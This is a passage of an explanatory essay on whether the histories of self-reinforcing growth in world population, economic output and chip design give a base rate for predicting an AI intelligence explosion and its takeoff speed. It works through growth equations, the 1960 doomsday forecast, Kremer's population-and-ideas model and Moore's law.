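# Base rates from past self-reinforcing systems and the burden of proof in debates over AI takeoff

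## What base rates, priors and self-reinforcing growth are

AI systems do a growing share of the research used to build better AI systems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites figures from Anthropic, a leading developer, indicating that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% five months earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's pace of development at about twice that of a year before.

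People who follow this work closely disagree about where it will lead. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects very rapid progress but no explosion, because he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors, including senior scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in September that a year's worth of advances could arrive in weeks. They also called such an explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and said that computing constraints, diminishing returns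 and slow training runs could prevent it.

Naam bases his argument for a slowdown on measurements of AI itself. Another argument is based on history. Populations, economies, chip design and science have all used their own output to grow further. They compounded for a while and then met limits, so according to this argument, people should presume that AI will too.

The case for an "intelligence explosion" goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

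### The vocabulary

A recursive system is one whose output raises its own capacity to produce more of that output. A savings account is a simple example, because the interest joins the balance and the larger balance earns more interest. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), gives the example of a microphone near a loudspeaker, where each trip round the loop makes the sound louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Eryk Salvaggio (2026), uses the same example to warn that the sound also breaks up into noise as it gets louder. Salvaggio expects AI agents that share the same training to converge on the same ideas unless something new enters the loop. Both descriptions of the microphone are correct. The loop increases the volume but doesn't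 improve the music, so it matters which output is being tracked.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-reinforcing growth in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build the next ones. Two METR researchers point out in a note (METR, 2026) that writers use the term in at least three ways. Some apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help to make better models, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to a process that runs without people. Nobody disputes that RSI in the first sense is already happening, but people disagree about how strong the feedback is and how long it stays strong.

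Suppose a builder has fitted 20 kitchens, and 15 of the jobs overran. The *base rate* of an outcome is how often it has occurred among comparable past cases, here 15 in 20, or 75%. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster chooses to treat as comparable, here all 20 kitchens. If the next job involves moving a gas pipe, and only four of the 20 did, the forecaster could use just those four, but would then have much less data.

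A *prior* is the probability one gives to a claim before weighing the evidence specific to it. A householder who knows only that 15 of the builder's 20 past jobs overran might start at 75% for an overrun, which puts the odds of finishing on time at 1 to 3. Suppose the plumber then finishes in the first week, as happened in three of the five jobs that ended on time (60%) and three of the 15 that overran (20%). The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the job will finish on time, it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 3 by this ratio gives even odds. Counting gives the same answer, since three of the six past jobs with early plumbing overran.

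Forecasting from the builder's record is the *outside view*. Forecasting from the plan for this particular kitchen, including the days set aside for tiling and for the worktop, is the *inside view*. The two can be combined, as with the early plumbing, which is a fact about this job that the builder's record helps to interpret.

No likelihood ratio can move a prior of exactly zero. According to Gizmodo, Good, who worked in the Bayesian tradition behind this arithmetic, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could in principle change his mind. Anyone who takes "it has never happened" to mean "it cannot happen" has set a prior of zero, so no evidence can change their estimate.

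*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Disputes about takeoff are mostly about how long this period would last. A child learning chess might take one summer or six years to go from being evenly matched with a parent to winning every game. The parent ends up losing either way, but has far longer to get used to it if the change takes six years.

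### Growth that feeds on itself

Let *x* be the size of whatever is growing: a balance, a population, some measure of AI capability. One equation covers three kinds of growth:

dx/dt = a · x^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which *x* grows. The constant *a* sets the general pace, and *b* sets how the speed responds to the size of *x*. When *x* is 1% larger, it grows about (1+b)% faster in absolute terms. Economists call this response an elasticity, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to determine it for AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

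The equation implies that each doubling of *x* takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before it. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes 2 × 2^(−b) years, and so on.

| b | First four doublings, in years | Years to grow sixteenfold | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 30 | linear |
| −½ | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | 14.5 | slower than exponential |
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | exponential |
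| ½ | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 5.1 | hyperbolic |
| 1 | 2, 1, ½, ¼ | 3.75 | hyperbolic |

Below zero, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. At zero, the doubling time stays constant, which is what "exponential" means. Above zero, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In the bottom row, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years, when the curve becomes vertical. Ord takes this series from a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In that model, AI researchers run on the computers they are speeding up, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next.

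Good's argument leaves out the sign of *b*. Even if every machine designs a better one, without end, *b* can be negative, and each improvement then arrives later than the previous pace would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good's word "unquestionably". They argue that the explosion need not follow if good ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if some input that the loop does not improve holds everything back.

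The sign of *b* is also hard to read off a graph. If *b* is 0.1 and the first doubling takes 2 years, the next three take 1.87, 1.74 and 1.62 years, and the curve goes vertical after about 30 years. Someone measuring the first two or three doublings with ordinary error could mistake the curve for an exponential. Ord stresses the same difficulty for AI, where the measurements are rough and the behaviour of the growth models depends on fine differences near the borderline.

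Ord's second reservation is about the equation itself, which treats feedback as continuous. In a real feedback loop, each round takes time, because someone must design the next model, train it and put it to work. Ord calls this time the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, however large the gain from each round. So a finding that growth is speeding up does not establish that it is heading for infinity in a finite time.

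Nobody expects a physical quantity to reach infinity anyway. The usual way to put in a limit is to add a ceiling, *K*, to the exponential case:

dx/dt = a · x · (1 − x/K)

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. While *x* is tiny compared with the ceiling *K*, growth is almost exponential. The proportional growth rate has fallen by half when *x* reaches half the ceiling, and it approaches zero near the ceiling. In one example, an exponential and a logistic curve both start at 1 and initially double every two years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. After eight years the exponential reaches 16 and the logistic curve 15.8. After 16 years they reach 256 and 204, and after 24 years 4,096 and 804. The first eight years of data contain almost no sign that a ceiling exists, let alone where it is. Early data are therefore weak evidence both for claims that exponential growth will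 continue indefinitely and for claims that it will slow.

We can also infer little from a ceiling about how fast a system grows on the way up. With the same ceiling of 1,000 and *b* at 1, hyperbolic growth reaches half the ceiling in about four years, while the logistic curve takes about 20. The hyperbolic climb from 16 to 500 takes roughly three months.

For this reason, it matters which meaning of "explosion" a writer intends. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, uses the term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Any limit on capabilities rules out the first kind of explosion, but the second can still happen if the limit is high enough. The second also doesn't require a positive *b*. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of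 the curve, would fit a decade of progress at the old pace into every year.

### Trend, mechanism and law

A *trend* is a regularity in past data, described without any claim about its cause. For example, a baker notices that a bowl of dough has doubled in volume every two hours since morning. The baker can predict that it will double again in the next two hours if conditions stay the same. If someone moves the bowl to the fridge, the trend no longer supports any forecast.

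A baker who knows that yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas has a *mechanism*, an account of what produces the trend and therefore what would end it. The baker can now say that cold will slow the rise, and that the rise will stop when the sugar runs out or the dough can no longer hold the gas. The baker may still not know how much the cold will slow the rise, but can predict the direction of the change and explain why.

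A *law* is a regularity that someone has shown to hold across a stated range of conditions. If the baker had timed doughs at every temperature from 15 to 30 degrees, with several flours, and found one formula that fitted them all, the baker would be justified in using it to predict the time in an unfamiliar kitchen at 19 degrees, but not in an oven at 200 degrees, which is far outside the tested range.

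AI forecasters have many trends to draw on. Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Someone extrapolating from the seven-month figure in 2023 would have predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the pace, and could not have foreseen the acceleration from that figure alone.

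Sceptics who expect AI to meet limits because past recursive systems did are also extrapolating a trend, across systems instead of across years. To apply it to AI, they need a mechanism that AI shares with those systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) outlines one, in which frictions and boundary conditions in natural finite systems usually reduce growth rates long before any singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. Finite resources almost certainly impose some ceiling, but that does not establish how high it is. Ord's list of possible limits for AI ranges from gaps in the training data, which might constrain growth early, to the resources of a solar system with a single star.

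### The argument from past systems

Written out, the historical argument has four steps:

1. AI research is a recursive system.
2. Past recursive systems compounded for a while and then met limits.
3. So a limit is the default expectation for AI research too.
4. So those who expect an explosion must show why AI differs.

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued along these lines, with science as a leading example. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, makes the related but more cautious point that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. This point doesn't depend on evidence from past systems, because it only denies that an early trend must continue.

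Step 1 is true but establishes little. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies arguably have some feedback, and that AI has had it for a long time. If any feedback is enough, the reference class includes nearly everything people have made, and most of it has feedback far too weak to matter. A narrower class, limited to systems with strong feedback, fits AI better but has only a handful of cases. This is the kitchen problem again, with much less data.

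"A limit" is ambiguous in the move from step 2 to step 3. It can mean that growth stops somewhere, which both camps accept, or that growth slows before AI has gone far beyond human researchers, which they dispute. Most of the argument's force depends on whether the record supports the second meaning. It does so only if past systems tended to reach their limits early by some measure that also applies to AI, and it is not obvious what that measure should be.

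Williams describes a broader version of the default that does not rely on recursive systems. It holds that crazy things rarely happen and that the largest and fastest transformation in history would be very crazy, so the prior should be low. Williams has some sympathy with this argument but also reports a case that calls for caution in using it. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. One miss does not discredit a method, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. But the result favours a rival who had said 50% by a likelihood ratio of about 22 to 1.

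Step 4 moves from probability to the *burden of proof*, meaning which side must supply evidence, how much it must supply, and what everyone presumes until it does. A low prior alone does not settle these questions. A householder may think a fire unlikely and still want the electrician to prove that the wiring is safe, rather than have the family prove that it isn't.

Testing the argument requires answering four questions about each past system. The first is what fed back into what, since a system where more output merely accompanied more growth does not belong in the class. The second is whether doubling times lengthened, held steady or shrank. The third is what eventually limited growth. This may have been a logistic ceiling or a *bottleneck*, an input that the loop does not improve and that comes to set the pace of the whole system, as a single oven does in a bakery that keeps hiring bakers.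 The fourth is how far the system had grown by then. A system that levelled off after two doublings and one that levelled off after a millionfold increase both met a limit, but they suggest very different futures for AI.

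## World population and economic output

Human population has a longer record than any other recursive system, and for much of that record it grew faster than exponentially. In 1960 three researchers published 13 November 2026 as the date when it would become infinite.

Population growth reinforces itself in two ways. People have children, who have children of their own, which would produce exponential growth if nothing else changed. People also invent things that let the same land support more people. This second loop can raise the growth rate itself, which is why the case matters for AI.

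### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) expressed the second loop as an equation in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers a population's growth rate. The resulting logistic curve fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that crowding has this effect on creatures that cannot communicate and so compete with one another, whereas people can form coalitions. In the extreme case, humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature, and each additional person makes that player stronger. The growth rate per person would then rise with population.

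They made the growth rate per person proportional to N^(1/k), where *N* is the population, and estimated *k* from the data. The exponent 1/k is the *b* in the growth equation introduced earlier. If *b* is positive, the projected population reaches infinity at a finite date.

To find the date, they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and threw out figures that seemed to have been copied from one another. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible. With *t* as the year, the result was:

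N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The root mean square error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was about 7%. Since *k* was 0.99, *b* is about 1.01, and each doubling takes roughly half the time remaining, and so roughly half as long as the one before. By the formula, the population of 1960 would double in 34 years, that of 2016 in five and a half years, and that of January 2026 in about five months.

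The point 0.87 of the way through a year falls in mid-November, but the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The paper also claims that the equation is reliable. Using the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the authors said, they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation.

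That 4% is a share of the years since Christ, which is a misleading measure of distance on this curve. By the formula, population doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1958, but it would have to double infinitely many times between 1958 and doomsday. The 5.5-year margin reflects how precisely the data determine the date if the equation is correct, and does not include the chance that the equation stops applying.

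Running the equation backwards gives an idea of where it stops applying. It puts about 200,000 people on Earth a million years ago, which is not absurd. But it also puts the first human, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, although the highest estimate the authors could find for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. They offered this calculation in fun, and noted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past.

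Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster meant the equation as a warning to get people's attention. The paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. This would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. The paper passes on suggestions for doing so, including heavy taxes on larger families.

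### How the forecast fared

The formula gives 5.5 billion people for 1993, and the United Nations figure is about 5.6 billion. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the population was 6.1 billion, and 16.9 billion for 2016, when it was 7.5 billion. For the start of 2026 it gives just over 200 billion. The actual population this autumn was about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

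The forecast held for about three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, also speaking to Gibbs, dated its failure to around 1993, halfway to doomsday. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994.

The growth rates show a different pattern. The table compares the formula with averages of published estimates from *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014).

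| Year | Formula, billions | Estimated, billions | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Estimated yearly growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | | |

In the 1960s population grew faster than the formula predicted, and by 1970 it was about 12% above the predicted level. Growth then stopped accelerating. By the 1980s it was well below the predicted rate, but because of the earlier lead, population stayed above the predicted level until the mid-1990s. For more than a decade after the acceleration ended, the forecast would have looked successful to anyone who checked only total population. Umpleby's 1987 defence of the forecast, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", was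 correct about total population.

Taagepera puts the break earlier still. He fits the same kind of curve to the years 400 to 1900 only, and it matches most of the estimates to within 5%. The exceptions are the spurts around 1200 to 1300 and in 1850, and the dip after the Black Death. This curve goes to infinity in 1980, but actual population was already about 11% below it by 1940 and 28% below by 1960. According to Taagepera, other researchers' curves go to infinity later, between 2005 and 2027, because they included 20th-century data in which the slowdown had begun.

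The 1960 formula's success therefore came partly from fitting one curve to two growth regimes. Changing the data moved the predicted date of infinite population by almost half a century, far more than the stated margin of 5.5 years.

In 1961, *Science* printed several letters about the 1960 paper, and the demographer Ansley Coale was among the critics. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* also lists the original authors' 1962 reply, whose title distinguishes "projections" from "forecasts". A projection describes what will happen if a pattern continues, while a forecast includes the claim that it will continue. The 1960 paper states this condition in its subtitle but not in its main title.

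The pattern could not have continued until doomsday. By early 2025 the formula requires growth of 53% a year. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so even if nobody died, each would have had to bear two children a year. Ord's point about generation time applies here, because pregnancy and childhood set a minimum length for each round of the loop. Crowding would have come much later, since the formula's population, spread over all the Earth's land, reaches the density of Mumbai only about three and a half weeks before doomsday. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015) puts that density at more than 50,000 people per square mile.

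Cohen told Gibbs that population growth stopped accelerating because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility von Foerster had left out. Neither biological limits nor lack of space caused the change. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that population growth peaked in the 1960s and that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut proposed in von Foerster's paper. China restricted family size by law, but in most countries couples had fewer children without anything like a peoplo-stat. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

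When the day came this November, most commentators treated the prediction as a curiosity and noted that many governments now worry about too few births. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s "doomsday" equation*, objected to judging von Foerster's paper as a failed forecast. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster and says it was meant partly to show that extrapolating past data is hopeless in a system that can regulate itself. That account fits the paper's closing pages better than its middle, where the authors say they can predict doomsday to within about ten years. Whatever the paper's purpose, its equation has no term for self-regulation.

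Forecasters who did assume a ceiling were no more accurate. In the 1830s the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst, who devised the logistic curve, used it to estimate Belgium's maximum population at 6.6 million. He later raised the estimate to 9.4 million, but Nautilus reports that the country had 11 million people by 2015. The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted the same curve to American census data from 1790 to 1910. It matched the data very well and gave a limit of about 200 million, which the United States passed in 1968. Pearl's limit for the world was 2 billion, which had been passed by 1930.

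Verhulst and Pearl predicted too little population growth because they assumed a fixed ceiling, which farmers and engineers kept raising. Von Foerster and his co-authors predicted too much because they accounted for the rising ceiling but didn't foresee that parents would have fewer children. All their curves fitted the past closely.

A more flexible equation can account for both kinds of failure. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) show in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* that exponential, logistic and doomsday growth are all approximations to a single equation. One constant, *K*, determines whether growth per person rises or falls as the population increases. They fit it at 0.072 before about 1970 and −0.032 afterwards. The equation describes this change, but nobody could have used it in 1960 to predict that *K* was about to change sign. They suggest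 that rising education may have been responsible. If *K* keeps its present value, the equation gives a population of about 74 billion in 2260, which they call unsustainable.

### People, ideas and the link that broke

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer described a fuller mechanism, in which a larger population produces more ideas and those ideas make it possible to support more people.

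The first link depends on an unusual property of ideas: any number of people can use the same idea without using it up. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population.

The second link comes from Malthus. Land is fixed, so for a given technology, more people means less food per person. When technology improves, incomes rise for a while and more children survive. Population then grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, so the only lasting effect of the improvement is a larger population.

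In symbols, let *A* be the level of technology, *p* the population and *α* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much extra hands add to output on fixed land. The model is:

output = A · p^α

growth rate of A = g · p

Income per person is A · p^(α−1). If that stays at subsistence, a 1% rise in *A* supports 1/(1−α)% more people, which gives:

growth rate of p = [g / (1−α)] · p

This is hyperbolic growth with *b* equal to 1, very close to the 1960 fit. Suppose *α* is one half, and 100 million people improve technology by 0.05% a year. Population then initially grows by 0.1% a year. At that constant rate it would double in about 700 years, but the growth rate rises with population, so it doubles in about 500. The 200 million people then improve technology twice as fast as the first 100 million did, so the next doubling takes about 250 years.

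Kremer first tested the model by comparing population growth with population size, using estimates going back a million years. Larger populations had generally grown faster until recent times. His second test used something close to a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people yield more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the regions' ranking by technology and population density matched their ranking by size, with Eurasia and Africa first, and the population of Flinders Island had died out.

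The second test is better evidence of a mechanism, because a smooth curve through world totals could have many causes. But it covers only five regions, and Eurasia had other advantages, including more plants and animals suited to farming.

Another objection is that the ancient world was hardly one coalition, since an invention in China might have taken centuries to reach Spain. Taagepera, who had developed a similar model of population and technology, answers that inventions only have to spread quickly compared with the population's doubling time, which was about 1,000 years after the year 400. His fit puts *b* at 1.43 instead of 1, which would suggest that contact between inventors matters as well as their number.

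The second link, from higher income to more people, broke. At subsistence, extra income meant more surviving children, but parents in richer societies have fewer children, and Kremer's fuller model allows population growth to fall once incomes are high enough. The first link held, and inventions continued to raise output, but the gains raised income per person instead of population, so they no longer increased the number of inventors through population growth.

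By Taagepera's averages, there were about 3.6 million people in 10,000 BCE, so population has doubled roughly 11 times since then. Population growth slowed while food output was still rising fast. Nautilus reports that grain production grew fivefold between 1900 and 2000, while population only quadrupled. Food, the resource people had watched since Malthus, was not what slowed population growth.

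### Growth in output

If the gains from ideas went into income after 1960, total output might have kept accelerating even though population did not. Economists measure total output as gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world economic output as a few exponential curves joined end to end, rather than one accelerating curve. The fitted doubling time was about 224,000 years for hunting, about 900 years for farming, and about six years for industry. The six-year figure is the pace the fitted curve is approaching, and the world economy has never sustained it. Growth in each new mode was well over a hundred times faster than in the one before, and output grew a few hundredfold during each mode.

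If another jump of similar size followed, world output would double every week or two. Hanson said that the pattern only weakly suggests this, which seems right given that there have been just two jumps. Unlike in von Foerster's model, growth within each mode is steady, so it may not speed up at all before a jump. Someone measuring output in the farming era would have found a stable doubling time of 900 years and no sign of the coming shift to industry.

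David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to a single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Von Foerster's equation is deterministic, so it gives the same population for a later date even if a plague strikes in between. Roodman's model is stochastic, with random shocks at every moment that have lasting effects, so a bad century lowers the starting point for the next. The same history can then lead to a range of futures. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output.

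Roodman read that date as a sign that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. He showed that such an economy can collapse instead of exploding when production uses up natural resources.

The last half-century is hard to reconcile with the single curve. If *b* were one half, a fourfold rise in output should double the growth rate. World output has risen more than fourfold since the early 1970s, but its growth rate has fallen from about 5% a year to about 3%. Under Roodman's model, this could be a run of bad luck. It could equally result from the broken link, and a model with only one variable cannot distinguish the two.

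In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped a few times, at the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with roughly steady growth in between. Early output figures are less reliable than population figures because they are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. Studying ancient output therefore adds little to studying ancient population.

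In Taagepera's collection, estimates of world population range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE and from 5 to 8 million for 8000 BCE. Population may therefore have halved or grown eightfold over those 2,000 years. A test for acceleration requires growth rates, but these estimates don't establish whether population grew or shrank.

His averages for later dates, spaced so that each is roughly double the last, don't look very smooth either:

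| Population | Year | Years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 5000 BCE | |
| 14 million | 3000 BCE | 2,000 |
| 27 million | 2000 BCE | 1,000 |
| 50 million | 1000 BCE | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 500 BCE | 500 |
| 214 million | 1 CE | 500 |
| 398 million | 1200 | 1,200 |
| 771 million | 1750 | 550 |
| 1.6 billion | 1900 | 150 |
| 3.0 billion | 1960 | 60 |
| 6.0 billion | 2000 | 40 |

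Doubling times fell from 2,000 years to 40, a change large enough to show even in rough data. But on a curve with *b* at 1, each doubling should take half as long as the last, and the one that ended in 1200 took more than twice as long as the one before. Population did not grow during the first four centuries CE, which Taagepera calls puzzling, and he suspects that some basic factor shifted around the year 200. Most of the acceleration after that comes in the last few rows, around the industrial revolution, as one would expect from a jump.

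These later estimates also weaken the 1960 result. The doomsday formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, less than half of the 214 million in the table. The formula's 7% error was measured against the 24 estimates collected for the 1960 paper, and estimates for the ancient world have since changed.

Growth may still have been hyperbolic. Random shocks like those Roodman includes could produce the long pause, and Kremer's island evidence does not depend on the totals. But Garfinkel's argument makes the smooth curve weak evidence by itself, so anyone who expects output to accelerate again has to argue from a mechanism.

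### Turning money into researchers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed such a mechanism in the 2019 essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, based on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander labelled it very speculative. On his account, growth was heading for a singularity until about 1960, when falling birth rates ended that trend. Before then, more wealth had meant more food, more people and so more inventors. Afterwards, a rich society could send a larger share of its people to university, but that share can't go above 100%, and more wealth no longer increased the population of possible researchers.

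AI could restore the link between economic growth and the number of researchers. If machines can do research, money can buy computers to run AI researchers, whose discoveries make more money. These AI researchers would not have to be smarter than people if their number grew with the economy, as the human population once did.

Kremer's equations can include AI research if the population in the formula for ideas is replaced with people plus machine researchers, and the number of machines rises in proportion to output. While machines do a small part of the research, growth barely changes. Once they do most of it, the growth rate rises with output and the curve is hyperbolic again. This feedback could also be faster than feedback through population growth. Taagepera's fit includes a reaction time of 23 years, which he connects with the time a child takes to reach adulthood, whereas a company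 with spare computers can start another copy of a model immediately.

One weakness of the argument is that the word "restore" assumes growth was once hyperbolic and heading toward a singularity. If Garfinkel is right that the older data cannot distinguish hyperbolic growth from a couple of jumps, this may never have been true. The argument would then lose its historical support, though the mechanism could still work.

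Kremer's first link also assumes that each additional person is another chance of a new idea. Two people who grew up in different villages with different problems to solve are unlikely to duplicate each other's ideas closely, but a thousand copies of one model might. Salvaggio worries that agents with the same training converge on the same ideas. If so, the number of machines would be a poor guide to the number of discoveries.

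Turning discoveries into output requires factories, energy, trials and construction, and any of these could become the bottleneck that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Ideas may also become harder to find. Kremer's simple equation leaves this out, and formal models of automated research differ mainly in how much it matters.

A further objection, based on the history of population, is that people may choose to break the link again. Parents in 1960 could have afforded more children than their grandparents, but they preferred other things. Shareholders, voters or governments could likewise spend the proceeds of AI on something other than AI research. The comparison is imperfect, because birth rates fell through hundreds of millions of separate decisions, while a few companies and states control most of the largest computing clusters. If those few compete, each has a reason to keep investing,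 whereas parents had no similar reason to keep having more children.

This is why people on opposite sides of the takeoff dispute can cite the same case. A sceptic can point out that the curve fitted two thousand years of estimates and had a plausible mechanism, yet failed within a few decades for a reason missing from the equation. Someone in 1960 who presumed that something unspecified would intervene would have made a better forecast than the formula. Someone who expects an explosion can reply that Verhulst and Pearl had already made the same presumption and been wrong, as population passed one after another of their predicted ceilings. They can add that growth finally slowed because people wanted fewer children, a cause that doesn't apply to computers.

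They agree on most of those facts but disagree about whether AI is a new recursive system or a replacement part for the old one. If it is a new system, population counts towards a base rate of slowing, as an earlier case that accelerated for a long time and then slowed. If it is a replacement part, the centuries before 1960, when both links worked, are a better guide to AI than the decades since.

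## Computer chips and Moore's law

Computers already help design their successors, which makes chips a closer analogy to AI than population is. Engineers write code that describes what a new chip should do. Software on existing computers turns that description into logic circuits, places each transistor, routes the wires and simulates the result before the chip is made. Faster chips run this software faster, so engineers can attempt larger designs. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, and placing them by hand at one per second would take about 6,600 years.

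A second loop runs through money. Better chips sell into more products, and the revenue pays for more research.

A commenter on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias cited decades of Moore's law as proof that self-improvement is nothing new, since computers do more of the design work with each generation. Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting its own thinking involves a different kind of feedback that is absent from past trends. Chip design software does leave much of the work to people, who choose the architecture, develop new materials and get factories running. Even if software did half of a project instantly, the project would still take half as long as before.

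### What Moore counted

Gordon Moore (1965) first described the trend in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, while he was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. He asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components divides the chip's cost among more of them, but it also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the chip. The number that minimized the cost per component was about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected this to continue for ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

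Moore's original observation was about the most economical number of components on a chip, not computing speed. He based it on a graph with five points.

Ten years later the forecast had come true. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its causes. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, or 16 doublings in 16 years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. He saw no reason for the first two trends to slow, but thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four. Without cleverness, complexity would have doubled just over nine times in those 16 years, or once every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that by 1980 it would be doubling about every two years.

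According to Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), Moore had expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the remaining gains from clever design over several years. The chip failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, so the slowdown came almost at once. This was earlier than Moore had predicted, but he was right about the new pace. Because he understood the mechanism, he had foreseen a change that nobody could have predicted by extending the 1965 line.

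Mollick also argues that Moore's law looks so accurate because people kept rewording it. The predicted doubling time went from one year to two. The law was mainly about memory chips around 1980 and later about processors. A popular version is about a different quantity, performance, which is supposed to double every 18 months. Moore's law is therefore several forecasts, some of which replaced ones that had stopped working, rather than a single forecast that held for half a century.

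### The effort behind a steady exponential

Even where the two-year doubling did hold, it took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of various technologies with the research that produced it. They define research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and 200 researchers later produce the same 2%, research productivity has halved.

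The four economists counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This method includes spending on laboratory equipment, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less. For chips, the economists added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. If a company also had other lines of business, they used its patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors.

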